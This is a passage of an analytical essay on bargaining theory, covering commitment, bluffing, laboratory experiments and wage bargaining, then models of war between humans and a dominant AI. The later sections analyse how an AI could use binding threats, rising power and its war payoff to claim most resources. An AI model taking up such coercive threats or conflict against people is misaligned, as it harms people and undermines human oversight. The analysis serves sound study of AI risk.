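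Commitment can also be a matter of degree. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets players hold to their demands or give way at a cost that rises with the amount they concede. Ruth can then raise her demand as long as Karl would rather give way than wait and she would rather wait than give way. If both are equally patient and their costs are proportional to the concession and very high, their shares are in the same ratio as their costs per unit conceded. If conceding a unit costs Ruth twice as much as it costs Karl, she gets about 67.

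### Pretending to be unable to yield

Someone who can't bind themselves may still pretend to be stubborn. Suppose there is a small chance that Ruth or Karl is stubborn, meaning someone who always demands 90 and can never accept less. Each knows only whether they themselves are stubborn. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 that ordinary bargainers will then imitate the stubborn ones. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, explain why. If only stubborn people demanded 90, Karl would take such a demand as proof that Ruth was stubborn and give in, so an ordinary Ruth would demand 90 too.

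When both sides do this, each waits for the other to give in. Suppose neither has an outside option and δ is 0.9. If Karl waits a round, he loses 1 of the 10 he could have by giving in now, but if Ruth gives in he gets 90. He is willing to wait even if the chance that she gives in next round is only about 1.4 per cent. The same is true for her, so the standoff can last a long time. On average, each ordinary bargainer gets only about 10, although they could have had 50 each.

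*On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) showed that outside options can stop bargainers from pretending to be stubborn. Suppose both sides can leave for 15. Karl would rather leave than accept 10, even if he were certain that Ruth was stubborn. An ordinary Ruth can't gain by pretending, so only a truly stubborn Ruth would demand 90, and Karl leaves as soon as she does. Two ordinary bargainers show that they are ordinary as soon as they can and settle for about 50 each. Compte and Jehiel found a similar result when only one party has an outside option or when the options become available later.

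Under the basic principle, an outside option of 15 would not help Karl. Here it can raise his share from about 10 to about 50, although he never uses it against an ordinary opponent. It helps him much more against a bluffer than against someone who is actually bound to her demand. If Ruth can choose her commitment after learning about his option, she demands 85 and he gets only 15.

Karl's option protects him only if it is better than what the stubborn demand would leave him. An option of 15 removes the reason to imitate someone who demands 90, but not someone who demands 80, since Karl would rather take 20 than leave.

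The result also depends on which stubborn types might exist. Fanning points out that Compte and Jehiel considered only stubborn types who offer less than the other side's outside option. In his own model, stubborn types are very rare but may demand almost any price. Ordinary bargainers still imitate them, but if the seller knows the buyer's value and outside option, the outcome is close to what the outside option principle predicts. Sanktjohanser (2025) instead lets stubborn types choose their first demand. When these types are rare, any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium, so the theory predicts very little.

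Heggedal and colleagues tested the idea with students who bargained over a sum that shrank by 10 per cent a round. In some sessions, a quarter of a student's opponents were robots that always demanded 70 per cent, and the students knew this. Without an outside option, 45 per cent of the students' opening demands matched the robots' 70 per cent. When either side could leave and take a third of the sum, the share was only 13 per cent.

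This is good evidence that people see when a bluff can't work. But the students didn't earn more overall, because they walked out more often than the theory predicts, frequently over offers they considered unfair. In sessions without robots, outside options hardly changed the share of very high demands (11 per cent without them, 10 per cent with them). Heggedal and colleagues suspect that these students had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand.

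A party can also bluff about the value of its outside option. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, consider disputes that a court, an arbitrator or a war could settle. A party with a strong case threatens to settle the dispute this way whenever it can, so a party with a weak case sometimes makes the same threat to look strong.

### AIs that choose how they will bargain

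AIs might be able to make commitments that people can't. DiGiovanni's June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, disputing some resource. They might be dividing computing power, settling a lawsuit or deciding what values to give a successor they train together.

Each AI chooses a program, a procedure that bargains for it and can take the other's program into account. The model has two phases, before and after the time T when each AI learns which program the other has committed to.

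Before T, each AI can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit itself, either to one program or to some limit on its later choice. For instance, it might hand its decisions to a successor trained to reason in a certain way.
- It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments.

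After T, the programs report their demands and what each AI will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each AI takes the action its program reported.

DiGiovanni gives a simple example in which Alice's program demands all 100 units of a resource if it can prove that Bob would eventually accept zero. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. If Bob would accept anything, Alice gets all 100. If Bob has the same program, neither would ever accept zero, so they can split the resource equally. If Bob has bound himself to demand 70, they fight, because Alice would be left with less than half.

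Under the outside option principle, Alice's threat to fight matters only if she prefers fighting to the 30 that Bob leaves her. If fighting is worth only 20 to her, Bob could ignore the threat. But her program will fight anyway. Alice can put pressure on Bob by committing in advance to do something worse for her than her best alternative.

Nash analysed threats of this kind in another game from 1953, where both players bind themselves to a threat before they make their demands. Suppose neither Ruth nor Karl has an outside option, but Karl can bind himself to a threat that would cost Ruth 30 and himself 10 if they don't agree. Agreement leaves them 140 better off in total than disagreement, and each gets half of that gain. Ruth ends up with 40 and Karl with 60, although he would never want to carry out the threat.

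DiGiovanni's model makes the strong assumptions that all commitments are fully credible, that neither AI has private information, and that only two AIs interact at a time. This last assumption leaves out any concern for reputation with others. The model also leaves out what the AIs' developers might do, such as training them to cooperate. But it doesn't assume that the AIs can read each other's source code, that they commit at the same time, or that they maximise expected utility.

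It also doesn't assume a Nash equilibrium, and DiGiovanni considers this one of its most important features. DiGiovanni leaves the full argument for a later post, but Nash's demand game shows why the assumption is doubtful. A split of 70–30 and one of 30–70 are both equilibria. If Alice expects the first and Bob the second, each demands 70 and there is no deal. Each demand is sensible given what that player expects, but nothing in the model guarantees that their expectations will match before T, when each AI may have to commit without knowing what the other has done.

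Closing a channel can be a tactic for the same reason. If Bob knows that Alice won't learn of an early demand for 70, he can't influence her by committing to it. She then has time to develop a more sophisticated program. But Bob might close his channel too, and then both could commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

### Commitments the other side can't see

Schelling insisted that a commitment has to be evident to the other side. If Ruth secretly binds herself to 90, Karl will bargain as he would have anyway. If he holds out for half, her commitment only prevents her from settling for 50.

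But Karl doesn't need to be certain that Ruth is bound before he gives in. Suppose his outside option is 5, and Ruth tells him she has bound herself to 90. If this is true, holding out gets him 5. If it is false, assume she will settle for 50. If q is the probability that it is true, holding out gets him 50 − 45q on average, while giving in gets him 10, so he should give in only if q is above 89 per cent. If she had said 60, giving in would get him 40, and he should give in if q is above 22 per cent. A bargainer whose commitments are hard to verify should therefore make more moderate demands.

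Even slight doubt can sometimes make a commitment useless. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, cites a 1995 result by Kyle Bagwell showing this for games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move imperfectly. For example, if Karl is certain beforehand that Ruth won't bind herself, he will dismiss any report that she has done so as a mistake, so she gains nothing by doing it. If he had thought she might well bind herself, a reliable report could still persuade him.

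Li's own result concerns a party that offers a contract and might later break it, such as a borrower. Lenders can't see how tempted the borrower would be to default. Under a standard restriction on what lenders infer from an offer, every borrower does only as well as the least trustworthy one would if lenders knew how tempted each borrower was. This matters for whether people can rely on promises, but it doesn't show that a hidden demand is useless when two parties divide a surplus.

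DiGiovanni's model is about two AIs, but humans facing a dominant AI could be in Karl's position. In the earlier example where a war would destroy half of what is at stake, each side got 50 under the principle, and fighting was worth only 5 to humans. If the AI could visibly bind itself to fight unless it got 90, humans would do better to accept 10. If fighting were worth 15 to them, they would do better to refuse, so the AI would have reason to ask for less.

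The weaker side therefore does not always benefit from being able to see what the stronger side has committed to. Tools for reading an AI's internal workings might let people check its promises, but they could also let the AI prove that it is committed to its threats. Refusing to look helps only if the AI knows about the refusal before it commits. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help if the threat is already binding.

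## How people bargain in the laboratory and over wages

The calculations so far assume that people want as much money as they can get and can work out the consequences of each refusal. Real bargainers may care about fairness, misjudge each other or settle on a convenient round number. Experimenters can test how much these departures matter by giving two people a sum to divide and something to fall back on, because split-the-difference and deal-me-out then often predict quite different deals.

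### An empty threat or a fair split

Binmore and colleagues ran such a test in 1989. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to divide £7, and one member of each pair had an outside option worth £0, £2 or £4. The table shows what that person should get under each rule, ignoring the small advantage of making the first offer.

| Outside option | Share under split-the-difference | Share under deal-me-out |
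|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £4.50 | £3.50 |
| £4 | £5.50 | £4.00 |

An outside option of £2 made little difference, and most agreements stayed close to an even split. When the option was worth £4, its owner tended to get about £4, well short of the £5.50 predicted by split-the-difference. Deal-me-out clearly fit the results better.

But these results don't show why it did better, because two explanations predict the same three numbers. The subjects may have understood that a threat to leave for £2 was empty. Or they may have thought an even split was fair, and moved away from it only when it would have given someone less than they could get by leaving.

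### Too much, too little and exactly half

Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader experiment that largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and its outcomes were often inefficient. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* varied the discount factor, the outside options, the chance that the talks would end and who went first, all in combination.

Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicts, and those with one seemed to expect this. Suppose Ruth can leave for 60, so Karl should ask for no more than 40. If he behaves like these subjects and asks for 50, and Ruth would rather leave than accept, he gets nothing instead of the 40 he could have had. A weaker party can therefore end up with less than the principle predicts by insisting on more.

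In this experiment, Kahn and Murnighan still tended to find larger differences in behaviour between versions of the game where the theory predicted larger differences. So it may be safer to use the principle to predict which way a deal will move than to predict the exact split.

Other experimenters have found that people don't take full advantage of a strong bargaining position. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their fallbacks by doing a simple, repetitive task, since people may feel more entitled to use an advantage they have worked for. Both sides knew the sum to be divided and both fallbacks. Some subjects played Nash's demand game, in which each side makes one demand, at the same time as the other. Others could exchange proposals freely until a deadline, and got their fallbacks if they hadn't agreed by then.

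In each game, the fallback was what both people would get if they failed to agree, and the sum didn't shrink while they talked, so neither game had an outside option like Ruth's. Split-the-difference is therefore the natural prediction, and Anbarci and Feltovich use it. A person's share should rise by half a unit for each extra unit of their own fallback and fall by half a unit for each extra unit of the other person's.

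When neither fallback was worth more than half the sum, subjects in the demand game reacted far less than predicted. They reacted more strongly when they could exchange proposals freely, but still less than predicted. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fallback was worth more than half the sum. Subjects then reacted more strongly in both games, and roughly as much as predicted in the game with free proposals.

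Anbarci and Feltovich call the even split a "security blanket". If Ruth's fallback is 40 and she accepts 50, she still gains from the deal, though less than Karl does. If her fallback is 60, accepting 50 leaves her 10 worse off. An even split is especially tempting in the demand game because the players can't exchange proposals, and half is the one demand each can be fairly sure the other will think of.

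The result for high fallbacks doesn't quite show that people split the difference, because deal-me-out predicts the same overall responsiveness. Anbarci and Feltovich measure this by adding the effect of a person's own fallback to the effect of the other side's. Under split-the-difference, each effect is a half, so the total is one. Under deal-me-out, when someone's fallback exceeds half the amount being divided, that person's share rises by a full unit for each unit of their own fallback and doesn't depend on the other side's, so the total is also one. The two rules still predict different shares. With fallbacks of 60 and 10, the stronger side gets 75 under split-the-difference and 60 under deal-me-out.

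Older experiments suggest that people can agree to an even split even when one side gives up a lot of money by doing so. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one person could get about 80 per cent of the money without an agreement. A substantial number of pairs still divided it equally. The subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to bargain hard.

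Hoffman and Spitzer returned to the question in 1985 and let some subjects win the stronger position in a game of skill. Winning the position made little difference by itself. Subjects exploited their advantage only when they believed they had earned it and the instructions also made clear that exploiting it was acceptable. The instructions had the larger effect, though purely strategic bargainers would have exploited their advantage without being told they could.

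People also seem to treat an exactly equal split as special. In an experiment by Werner Güth and others, which Anbarci and Feltovich also describe, a proposer could demand either 85 per cent of the money or one fixed alternative. Proposers chose 85 per cent much less often when the alternative was 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55. If they had merely disliked large inequalities, 45 or 55 should have been nearly as attractive as 50.

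### Free bargaining and the price of equality

Most real negotiations have no rule about whose turn it is to make an offer. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, studied this kind of bargaining with 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. They could chat, make or withdraw proposals, and quit at any time. If they didn't agree, each got a set number of hens that depended on their farm in that round.

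The hens laid more eggs on some farms than on others, and some farms paid heavy tax on production above a limit. An equal division of the hens could therefore lead to very unequal earnings. An on-screen calculator showed the subjects what both of them would earn from any deal.

The most common agreement gave both sides equal earnings. But when Navarro and Veszteg measured how far the agreements were from the predictions of several rules, the predictions of deal-me-out were closest on average. The Nash solution with the fallbacks as its disagreement point predicted the agreements poorly.

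These two findings fit together because the subjects behaved differently when equal earnings would have left one person with less than their fallback. This was true in five of the twelve situations. In those five, equal deals were much less common, and most of the other agreements gave each side at least its fallback.

Even so, a significant number of people accepted less than they could have had by refusing. They did this when an equal split left one person with up to 44 per cent less than their fallback, but rarely when the loss was 62 per cent or more. Navarro and Veszteg add that they can't locate the cut-off precisely with their design.

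In a division of 100, someone who accepts an even split always gives up less than 62 per cent of their fallback. If Ruth takes 50 when she could leave for 60, she gives up about 17 per cent. She gives up 37.5 per cent if her option is 80, and slightly less than half if it is 99. So some people in Ruth's position would probably accept an even split, and Karl would do better than the principle predicts. He shouldn't count on it, since nearly all these subjects were students, and those in Paris earned about €11 from the bargaining. A firm or a government with much more at stake may be less generous.

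Navarro and Veszteg also tested the conditions behind Nash's theory one by one. Their data support the condition that a pair's choice shouldn't change when other possible agreements disappear, which leads from an even split to deal-me-out. The data contradict Nash's condition that rescaling one side's payoffs shouldn't change the agreement. The subjects could see both sides' earnings and seem to have preferred equal amounts of money. This preference might have been weaker if the earnings had been hidden.

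### Strategy or a sense of fairness

Navarro and Veszteg note that deal-me-out had already predicted well under alternating offers, in the 1989 experiment and in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991). The results from Paris and Tokyo suggest that it also predicts fairly well where its usual justification doesn't apply. Navarro and Veszteg's subjects didn't take turns, the hens kept their value during the talks, and running out of time brought the same payoffs as quitting. The strategic argument for ignoring a poor fallback is much weaker there than in Ruth and Karl's game, so fairness probably explains at least part of the result.

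Evidence on promises supports the same conclusion. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, consider deals that no court will enforce. In one example, a hospital may pay for a doctor's training, and the doctor could then take the new skills to another hospital. They assume that people keep their word but that resisting the temptation to break it takes effort.

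Suppose Ruth and Karl are considering an informal agreement to share 100 equally, and Karl would later be tempted to keep more. If resisting that temptation is as bad for him as losing 10, the deal is worth 40 to him instead of 50. If he could get 45 elsewhere, he won't informally agree to an even split, although he would sign a binding contract for one. If he could get only 30 elsewhere, he accepts the even split, and neither the 30 nor the temptation changes his share.

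This is a version of deal-me-out in which the two sides split evenly unless one of them would rather refuse. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested it against three competing models, two of them versions of split-the-difference, and it clearly performed best. Their theory doesn't describe any haggling, so its success can't depend on who makes the next offer.

However, a fairness norm based only on the amounts can't easily account for Sloof's experiment. Once Sloof had allowed for subjects who disliked unequal outcomes, the proposers' freedom to leave mattered as the theory predicts. People evidently notice some strategic differences, even if, like the sellers in Chang and colleagues' experiment, they don't reason through a long chain of offers. To explain why experiments on alternating offers seem to disagree, Zwick and Mak conjecture that the same person can be a self-centred "gamesman" at some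 times but not at others.

The two explanations predict different outcomes when the two sides are unequally patient. If Ruth's discount rate is four times Karl's and offers are rapid, she gets 20 under the strategic model but still gets 50 under a norm of equal division.

If the weaker side gets half mainly because people feel that half is fair, the result could be different when one side is an AI. The AI might not share that feeling, or it might have learned it from human writing. Language models have been tested in many bargaining experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) uses alternating offers, and *More Than Just Style* (2026) uses a game with an exit response. However, a search found no experiment with language models that isolates the outside option principle.

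### Why unemployment may matter little for wages

Economists can also look for the principle in wage bargaining, where the stakes are higher than in the laboratory. In the standard model of the labour market, named after Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, a worker and a firm split the difference. The worker's fallback is what she could expect from returning to her job search. High unemployment makes that fallback worse, so it should push wages down.

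Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, object that neither side would carry out a threat to end the talks. Once a job-seeker and an employer find that both can gain from working together, each does better to hold out for a better deal than to search again. The wage then depends on how much each side loses from delay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker would produce 100 a day. Until she and the firm agree, she has the equivalent of 30 a day from benefits and free time, and the firm loses 10 a day on idle equipment. Agreeing makes them better off by 80 a day in total. If they split this gain equally, her wage is 70 and the firm keeps 30.

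Now suppose looking for work elsewhere is worth 60 a day to her, and a rise in unemployment cuts this to 45. Her wage stays at 70, because even 60 was too little to make her leave. If she and the firm instead split the difference, with job search as her fallback and zero as the firm's, her wage would fall from 80 to 72.5.

This can make recessions worse. Suppose the worker's output falls from 100 to 98, and hard times reduce the value of searching from 60 to 58. In the split-the-difference version, her wage falls from 80 to 78 and the firm still makes 20, so it has as much reason to hire as before. In the version where only delay matters, her wage falls from 70 to 69 and the firm's profit falls from 30 to 29, so firms hire less. Hall and Milgrom find that unemployment is much more sensitive to changes in productivity in their model than in the standard one, because wages absorb less of the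 shock.

The 2005 version of the paper also includes models in which the wage bargain partly depends on conditions in the wider labour market. This could happen, for example, if the talks might collapse by accident, since the worker would then have to search again whether she wanted to or not. And if searching became worth more than 70 to her, it would be a binding outside option and her wage would have to match it.

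### Benefits and rival job offers as tests

Governments sometimes raise unemployment benefits for some workers and not for others, which lets researchers test these ideas. If workers and firms split the difference, with job search as the worker's fallback, higher benefits should raise wages even for people who already have jobs.

The outside option principle predicts no such rise for most workers. Benefits are usually well below a worker's wage, so hardly anybody would quit to live on them, even if they became slightly more generous. The firm can keep paying the same wage, just as Karl can keep offering 50 when Ruth's outside option rises from 30 to 35.

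People hired out of unemployment, by contrast, may receive benefits while they bargain with an employer, in which case the benefits are an impasse payoff. In the calculation with a wage of 70, an extra 1 a day in benefits during the talks should raise the wage by half a unit. The wage might still not change if a job-seeker expects to lose her benefits for turning down a suitable offer, or if she accepts the wage the employer names without bargaining.

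The last possibility limits what such a test can show. The principle predicts that benefits won't affect wages for most people in work, but one would expect the same if employers set pay without negotiating.

Offers from other employers could also test the two rules, but it is hard to tell whether an offer was binding, because that depends on what the worker would have earned without it. Suppose the university economist earns 70,000 and is worth 100,000 to her employer, which has no other candidate. An offer of 75,000 should raise her pay to 75,000 under deal-me-out and to 87,500 under split-the-difference. Pay rises under both rules, so a raise alone doesn't show which one applies.

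An offer of 65,000 would be more revealing, because deal-me-out predicts no rise, while splitting the difference would take her to 82,500. But people rarely tell an employer about an offer worse than their present job, so the offers that come up in pay talks are mostly good ones. Changes in unemployment benefits, by contrast, mostly affect fallbacks that nobody with a decent job would take.

The size of the raise is informative only if one also knows how the talks went. A raise to exactly 75,000 would be consistent with the university having had a last chance to match the offer. A larger raise could mean that the two sides split the difference or that the economist could make a final demand, as in the model by Chen and colleagues.

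## When the alternative is to fight a stronger party

Going to war is an outside option, like resigning from a job, because it ends the talks for good. Unlike a resignation, which leaves the firm free to hire somebody else, war forces an outcome on the other side, and the party that chooses it may win everything. Political scientists have studied war this way since the 1990s, mostly between states, but the same calculations apply to humans and a dominant AI.

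### Which deals are better than war

Every war costs both sides something. If they could agree beforehand on the division the war would produce, they would get the same result without the deaths and damage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore asks why rational leaders ever fight.

In his example, two states can share $100 if they agree. If they go to war instead, each spends $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

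More generally, suppose A would win with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions cA and cB of the prize. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both prefer a deal to war if it gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB. The gap between these limits is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so such a deal exists whatever the odds. The costs depend partly on how much each side cares about winning. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, cA and cB are large even when a war would do little damage.

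The result requires that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the two sides can divide the prize into shares of any size. A throne can't be divided, but Fearon points out that rivals can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

We can't tell from the range which deal the parties will reach. As Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) note, Fearon uses a model with only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example, a state that makes such an offer and knows the other's costs can demand almost $70, leaving the other side barely more than the $30 it expects from war.

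### What a threat of war can achieve

The answer changes when both sides can make offers. In Powell's (1996) *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, two states take turns proposing a new division of the territory they hold between them. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-offer in the next round or attack. The winner of a war takes all the territory. In the simplest version, both states know the odds of winning and the costs of fighting.

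Suppose A holds 60 per cent of a territory and would win a war for all of it with probability 0.7. If A's losses from fighting would equal 15 per cent of the territory's value, war is worth 55 per cent to A, less than the 60 per cent it already has. A is then "satisfied", and its threat to attack is not credible. B can refuse to give up anything, even though A would probably win a war.

If the war would cost A only 0.05, fighting is worth 0.65. A is now "dissatisfied", and B gives up just enough land to bring A's share to 0.65. A can't get more by holding out. It would have only 0.60 for at least another round, and B would still offer only 0.65, because that is enough to prevent an attack.

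The two states can't both be dissatisfied, just as Ruth's and Karl's options couldn't both bind when offers were quick and a deal was worth making.

A related model in Powell's *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996) also covers prizes that lie partly idle until the two sides agree. A side is then dissatisfied if war is worth more to it than the share it would get if nobody could use force. When offers are quick and both sides know the costs, the outside option principle applies with war as the option, so a dissatisfied side gets its war payoff and the other side gets the rest.

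In both models, a side can attack only when it is answering an offer, so neither side can make a final offer.

### Humans and an AI that would probably win

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a prize of 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by c and the humans' payoff by k. Both sides know these figures and are equally patient, offers follow one another quickly, and neither side receives anything during the talks.

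Fighting is worth p − c to the AI. If that is more than one half, the AI gets p − c and humans get

1 − p + c.

If p − c is one half or less, they share equally.

With p = 0.95, c = 0.03 and k = 0.04, war is worth 0.92 to the AI and only 0.01 to humans.

| How the two sides settle | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option principle | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Split-the-difference | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| Final offer by the AI | 0.99 | 0.01 |

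A war would waste 0.07 in total, which the two sides save by agreeing. Under the outside option principle, humans get the whole saving. Each side gets half if they split the difference, and the AI gets all of it if it can make a final offer.

The humans' losses from war, k, don't appear in the formula 1 − p + c because the AI compares their offer with what it would get from war. Humans have to match that amount whether war would hurt them or ruin them. Their war payoff would matter only if it exceeded the 0.08 they keep, which it can't as long as war causes losses. Jake's prison sentence didn't affect the bribe for the same reason.

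The table below shows how small changes in the odds and costs would affect the humans' share.

| Change | Outside option principle | Split-the-difference | Final offer by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's chance of winning falls by 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| War costs the AI 0.01 more | +0.01 | +0.005 | 0 |
| War costs humans 0.01 less | 0 | +0.005 | +0.01 |

Shelters would lower k, while a way to cut the power to data centres would raise c and perhaps lower p. If it affected only c, being able to cut the power would improve the humans' deal under the principle but not against a final offer. Shelters would improve their deal against a final offer but not under the principle.

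If losing meant extinction, humans might consider k far larger than everything else at stake. Under the outside option principle, they would still get 0.08. But if the two sides split the difference, as they would if the main danger were an accidental war, humans would give up the entire prize once k reached 0.13.

### When victory becomes certain and cheap

As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, the humans' share under the principle approaches zero. They get 0.02 if p = 0.99 and c = 0.01, and 0.002 if p = 0.999 and c = 0.001. But certain defeat alone doesn't reduce their share to zero. If the AI were sure to win at a cost of 0.3, the humans would still get 0.3.

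How c changes with p depends on what a war would destroy. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) assumes that a war destroys a proportion d of the prize whoever wins. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. The AI's share in a deal can lie anywhere between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The printed formula omits the first "1 −" from the upper limit.

If the AI would win a war with probability p = 0.95 and the war would destroy a fraction d = 0.3 of what is at stake, war is worth 0.665 to the AI, so humans get 0.335 under the principle. The likely winner bears most of the damage because it would probably have owned whatever the war destroyed. As p approaches 1, the humans' share approaches d, rather than zero as it would if war destroyed nothing.

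Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expects the damage a fight does to the AI to shrink relative to what the AI can produce. Damage worth 3 units is 3 per cent of an output of 100, but only 0.3 per cent of an output of 1,000. This is an assumption of the model, not a result. It is more convincing for a fixed amount of damage than for an attack that would disable, say, a third of all data centres, however many there were.

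Even a small share might leave people better off than they were before AI. In Mohseni's main example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of them to be as well off as before. A share of 0.08 would then be slightly too little, but more than enough if resources became twenty times as productive. If the AI doesn't need humans or care about them, and would end up with everything if talks failed, humans can stay above their old standard of living only if c is larger than the share they need.

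The share an AI would accept also depends on its attitude to risk. In Powell's model, a side has to offer a dissatisfied opponent a share that the opponent values as much as the gamble of war. If the AI's costs of fighting are measured in the same units as its utility, a risk-averse AI whose utility is the square root of its share would accept about 0.85, leaving humans 0.15. A risk-seeking AI whose utility is the square of its share would accept no less than 0.96.

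Goldstein leaves AIs that are vastly stronger than humans out of his analysis because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. He compares them to people stepping on anthills.

### An AI that already holds most of the prize

A dominant AI might already run most of the economy when the talks begin. Suppose it receives 0.9 of the prize until there is a deal, while humans receive nothing and the other 0.1 goes unused because using it requires both sides. The two sides then bargain only over the unused 0.1 and split it equally, so the AI gets 0.95 and humans get 0.05. The AI's option of war no longer affects the split, because war is worth 0.92 to the AI, less than the 0.95 it gets from a deal.

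The AI's threat to fight is now empty, but humans are worse off than when they got 0.08. Making war costlier for the AI wouldn't help them. They would do better to reduce the AI's impasse payoff. If they could reduce it to 0.84, the AI would get 0.92 by haggling, the same as by fighting, and humans would get 0.08 again. Reducing it further wouldn't help, because the AI could still get 0.92 by fighting.

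The result is different if humans hold the remaining 0.1 themselves. Nothing lies idle, and without force the split would stay at 0.9 to 0.1. War is worth 0.92 to the AI, which is more than the 0.9 it already has, so the option of war binds and humans have to give up 0.02. They end up with 0.08, as in Powell's model of territory. Holding a tenth of the economy during the talks is therefore worth 0.03 to them.

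### Disagreement about who would win

Nobody fights in these examples, because each side knows what war is worth to the other and can rely on the deal. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs are unusually likely to lack both this knowledge and a deal they can rely on. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. They could be a single system, many copies of one system or something like a rebel movement, since a civil war doesn't require two governments.

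The principle assumes that both sides know the value of the outside option. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.95 while humans put it at 0.80. With the same costs as before, the AI won't accept less than 0.92 and humans won't accept less than 0.16. These claims add up to 1.08, so no deal can satisfy both. This happens whenever the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined costs of war, c + k, which are 0.07 here. When those costs are lower, a smaller disagreement can lead to war.

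Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of military victory. There has never been a war of this kind to learn from, biological weapons may be useless against software, and people have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. Many humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

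According to Fearon, ignorance can explain a war only if the two sides also have reasons to bluff or keep quiet, because otherwise they could tell each other what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and telling them the war plan would have helped them defeat it. Similarly, an AI that proved it could break into a military network might show humans which vulnerability to fix.

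The two sides may also agree on the odds without knowing each other's costs. Powell finds that the satisfied side then in effect makes its best take-it-or-leave-it offer and, in his other paper, that it will often accept some risk of war. Suppose humans think a war would cost the AI either 0.03 or 0.25, so that fighting is worth 0.92 or 0.70 to it. Offering 0.92 leaves humans with 0.08 for certain. Offering 0.70 leaves them with 0.30 if the AI's cost is high, but leads to a war worth 0.01 to them if it is low. The lower offer gives them more on average even if the AI's cost has only a 25 per cent chance of being high.

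The humans' own losses matter again. If a war would cost them as much as the whole prize (k = 1), they should make the lower offer only if they are more than 82 per cent sure that the AI's cost is high.

In Powell's model, the risk of war generally grows with the gap between the current division of benefits and the division a war would probably produce. A powerful AI that has almost nothing is therefore more dangerous in this respect than one that already has most of what it could win.

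To reduce these risks, Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities, war games, more research on how AI systems work internally, and AIs that analyse evidence similarly to humans. Better information would make war less likely but wouldn't necessarily get humans a better deal. If it showed that the AI would lose 0.03 from war rather than 0.25, humans would have to settle for 0.08 instead of the 0.30 they had hoped for.

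### When the AI is growing stronger

In the basic model, delay hurts both sides, and an outside option worth 0.92 of the prize today is still worth 0.92 of it tomorrow. If the AI is growing stronger, delay can help the AI while hurting humans. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to improve steadily with more data and computing power, to jump suddenly at times, and perhaps to grow very fast once AIs improve other AIs.

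Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.90 today and 0.95 in six months. If c is 0.03, war is worth 0.87 to it today. Based on today's value alone, the principle would give humans 0.13. But if the AI loses little by waiting, it can refuse every offer for six months and then get 0.92, so humans have to offer it nearly 0.92 now and keep little more than 0.08. Fighting at once would leave them only 0.06.

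If humans are still fairly strong, they may prefer to attack before they weaken. Suppose the prize is now an income that arrives every round, and all payoffs are averages per round. The odds are even today, but from the next round on the AI would win with probability 0.95. With c = 0.03 and k = 0.04, war today is worth 0.47 to the AI and 0.46 to humans. Both would prefer an even split forever, but nobody can make the AI keep to it once it is stronger.

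In Fearon's model of this problem, the rising side proposes terms in every round and the other side accepts or fights. From the next round on, the AI will leave humans only 0.01. To keep the peace today, it can at most give them the entire prize for one round. If δ is 0.9, peace is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 to humans. That is far less than 0.46, so they attack.

Humans would attack even if they expected 0.08 in later rounds, as the principle predicts, because peace would still be worth only 0.172 to them. To prevent the war, the AI would have to commit to leaving humans at least 0.4 in every later round. Humans in this example attack because of the peace terms they would have to accept, not because they expect the AI to attack them later.

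If p1 is the AI's chance of winning now and p2 its chance from the next round on, humans attack when

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)k.

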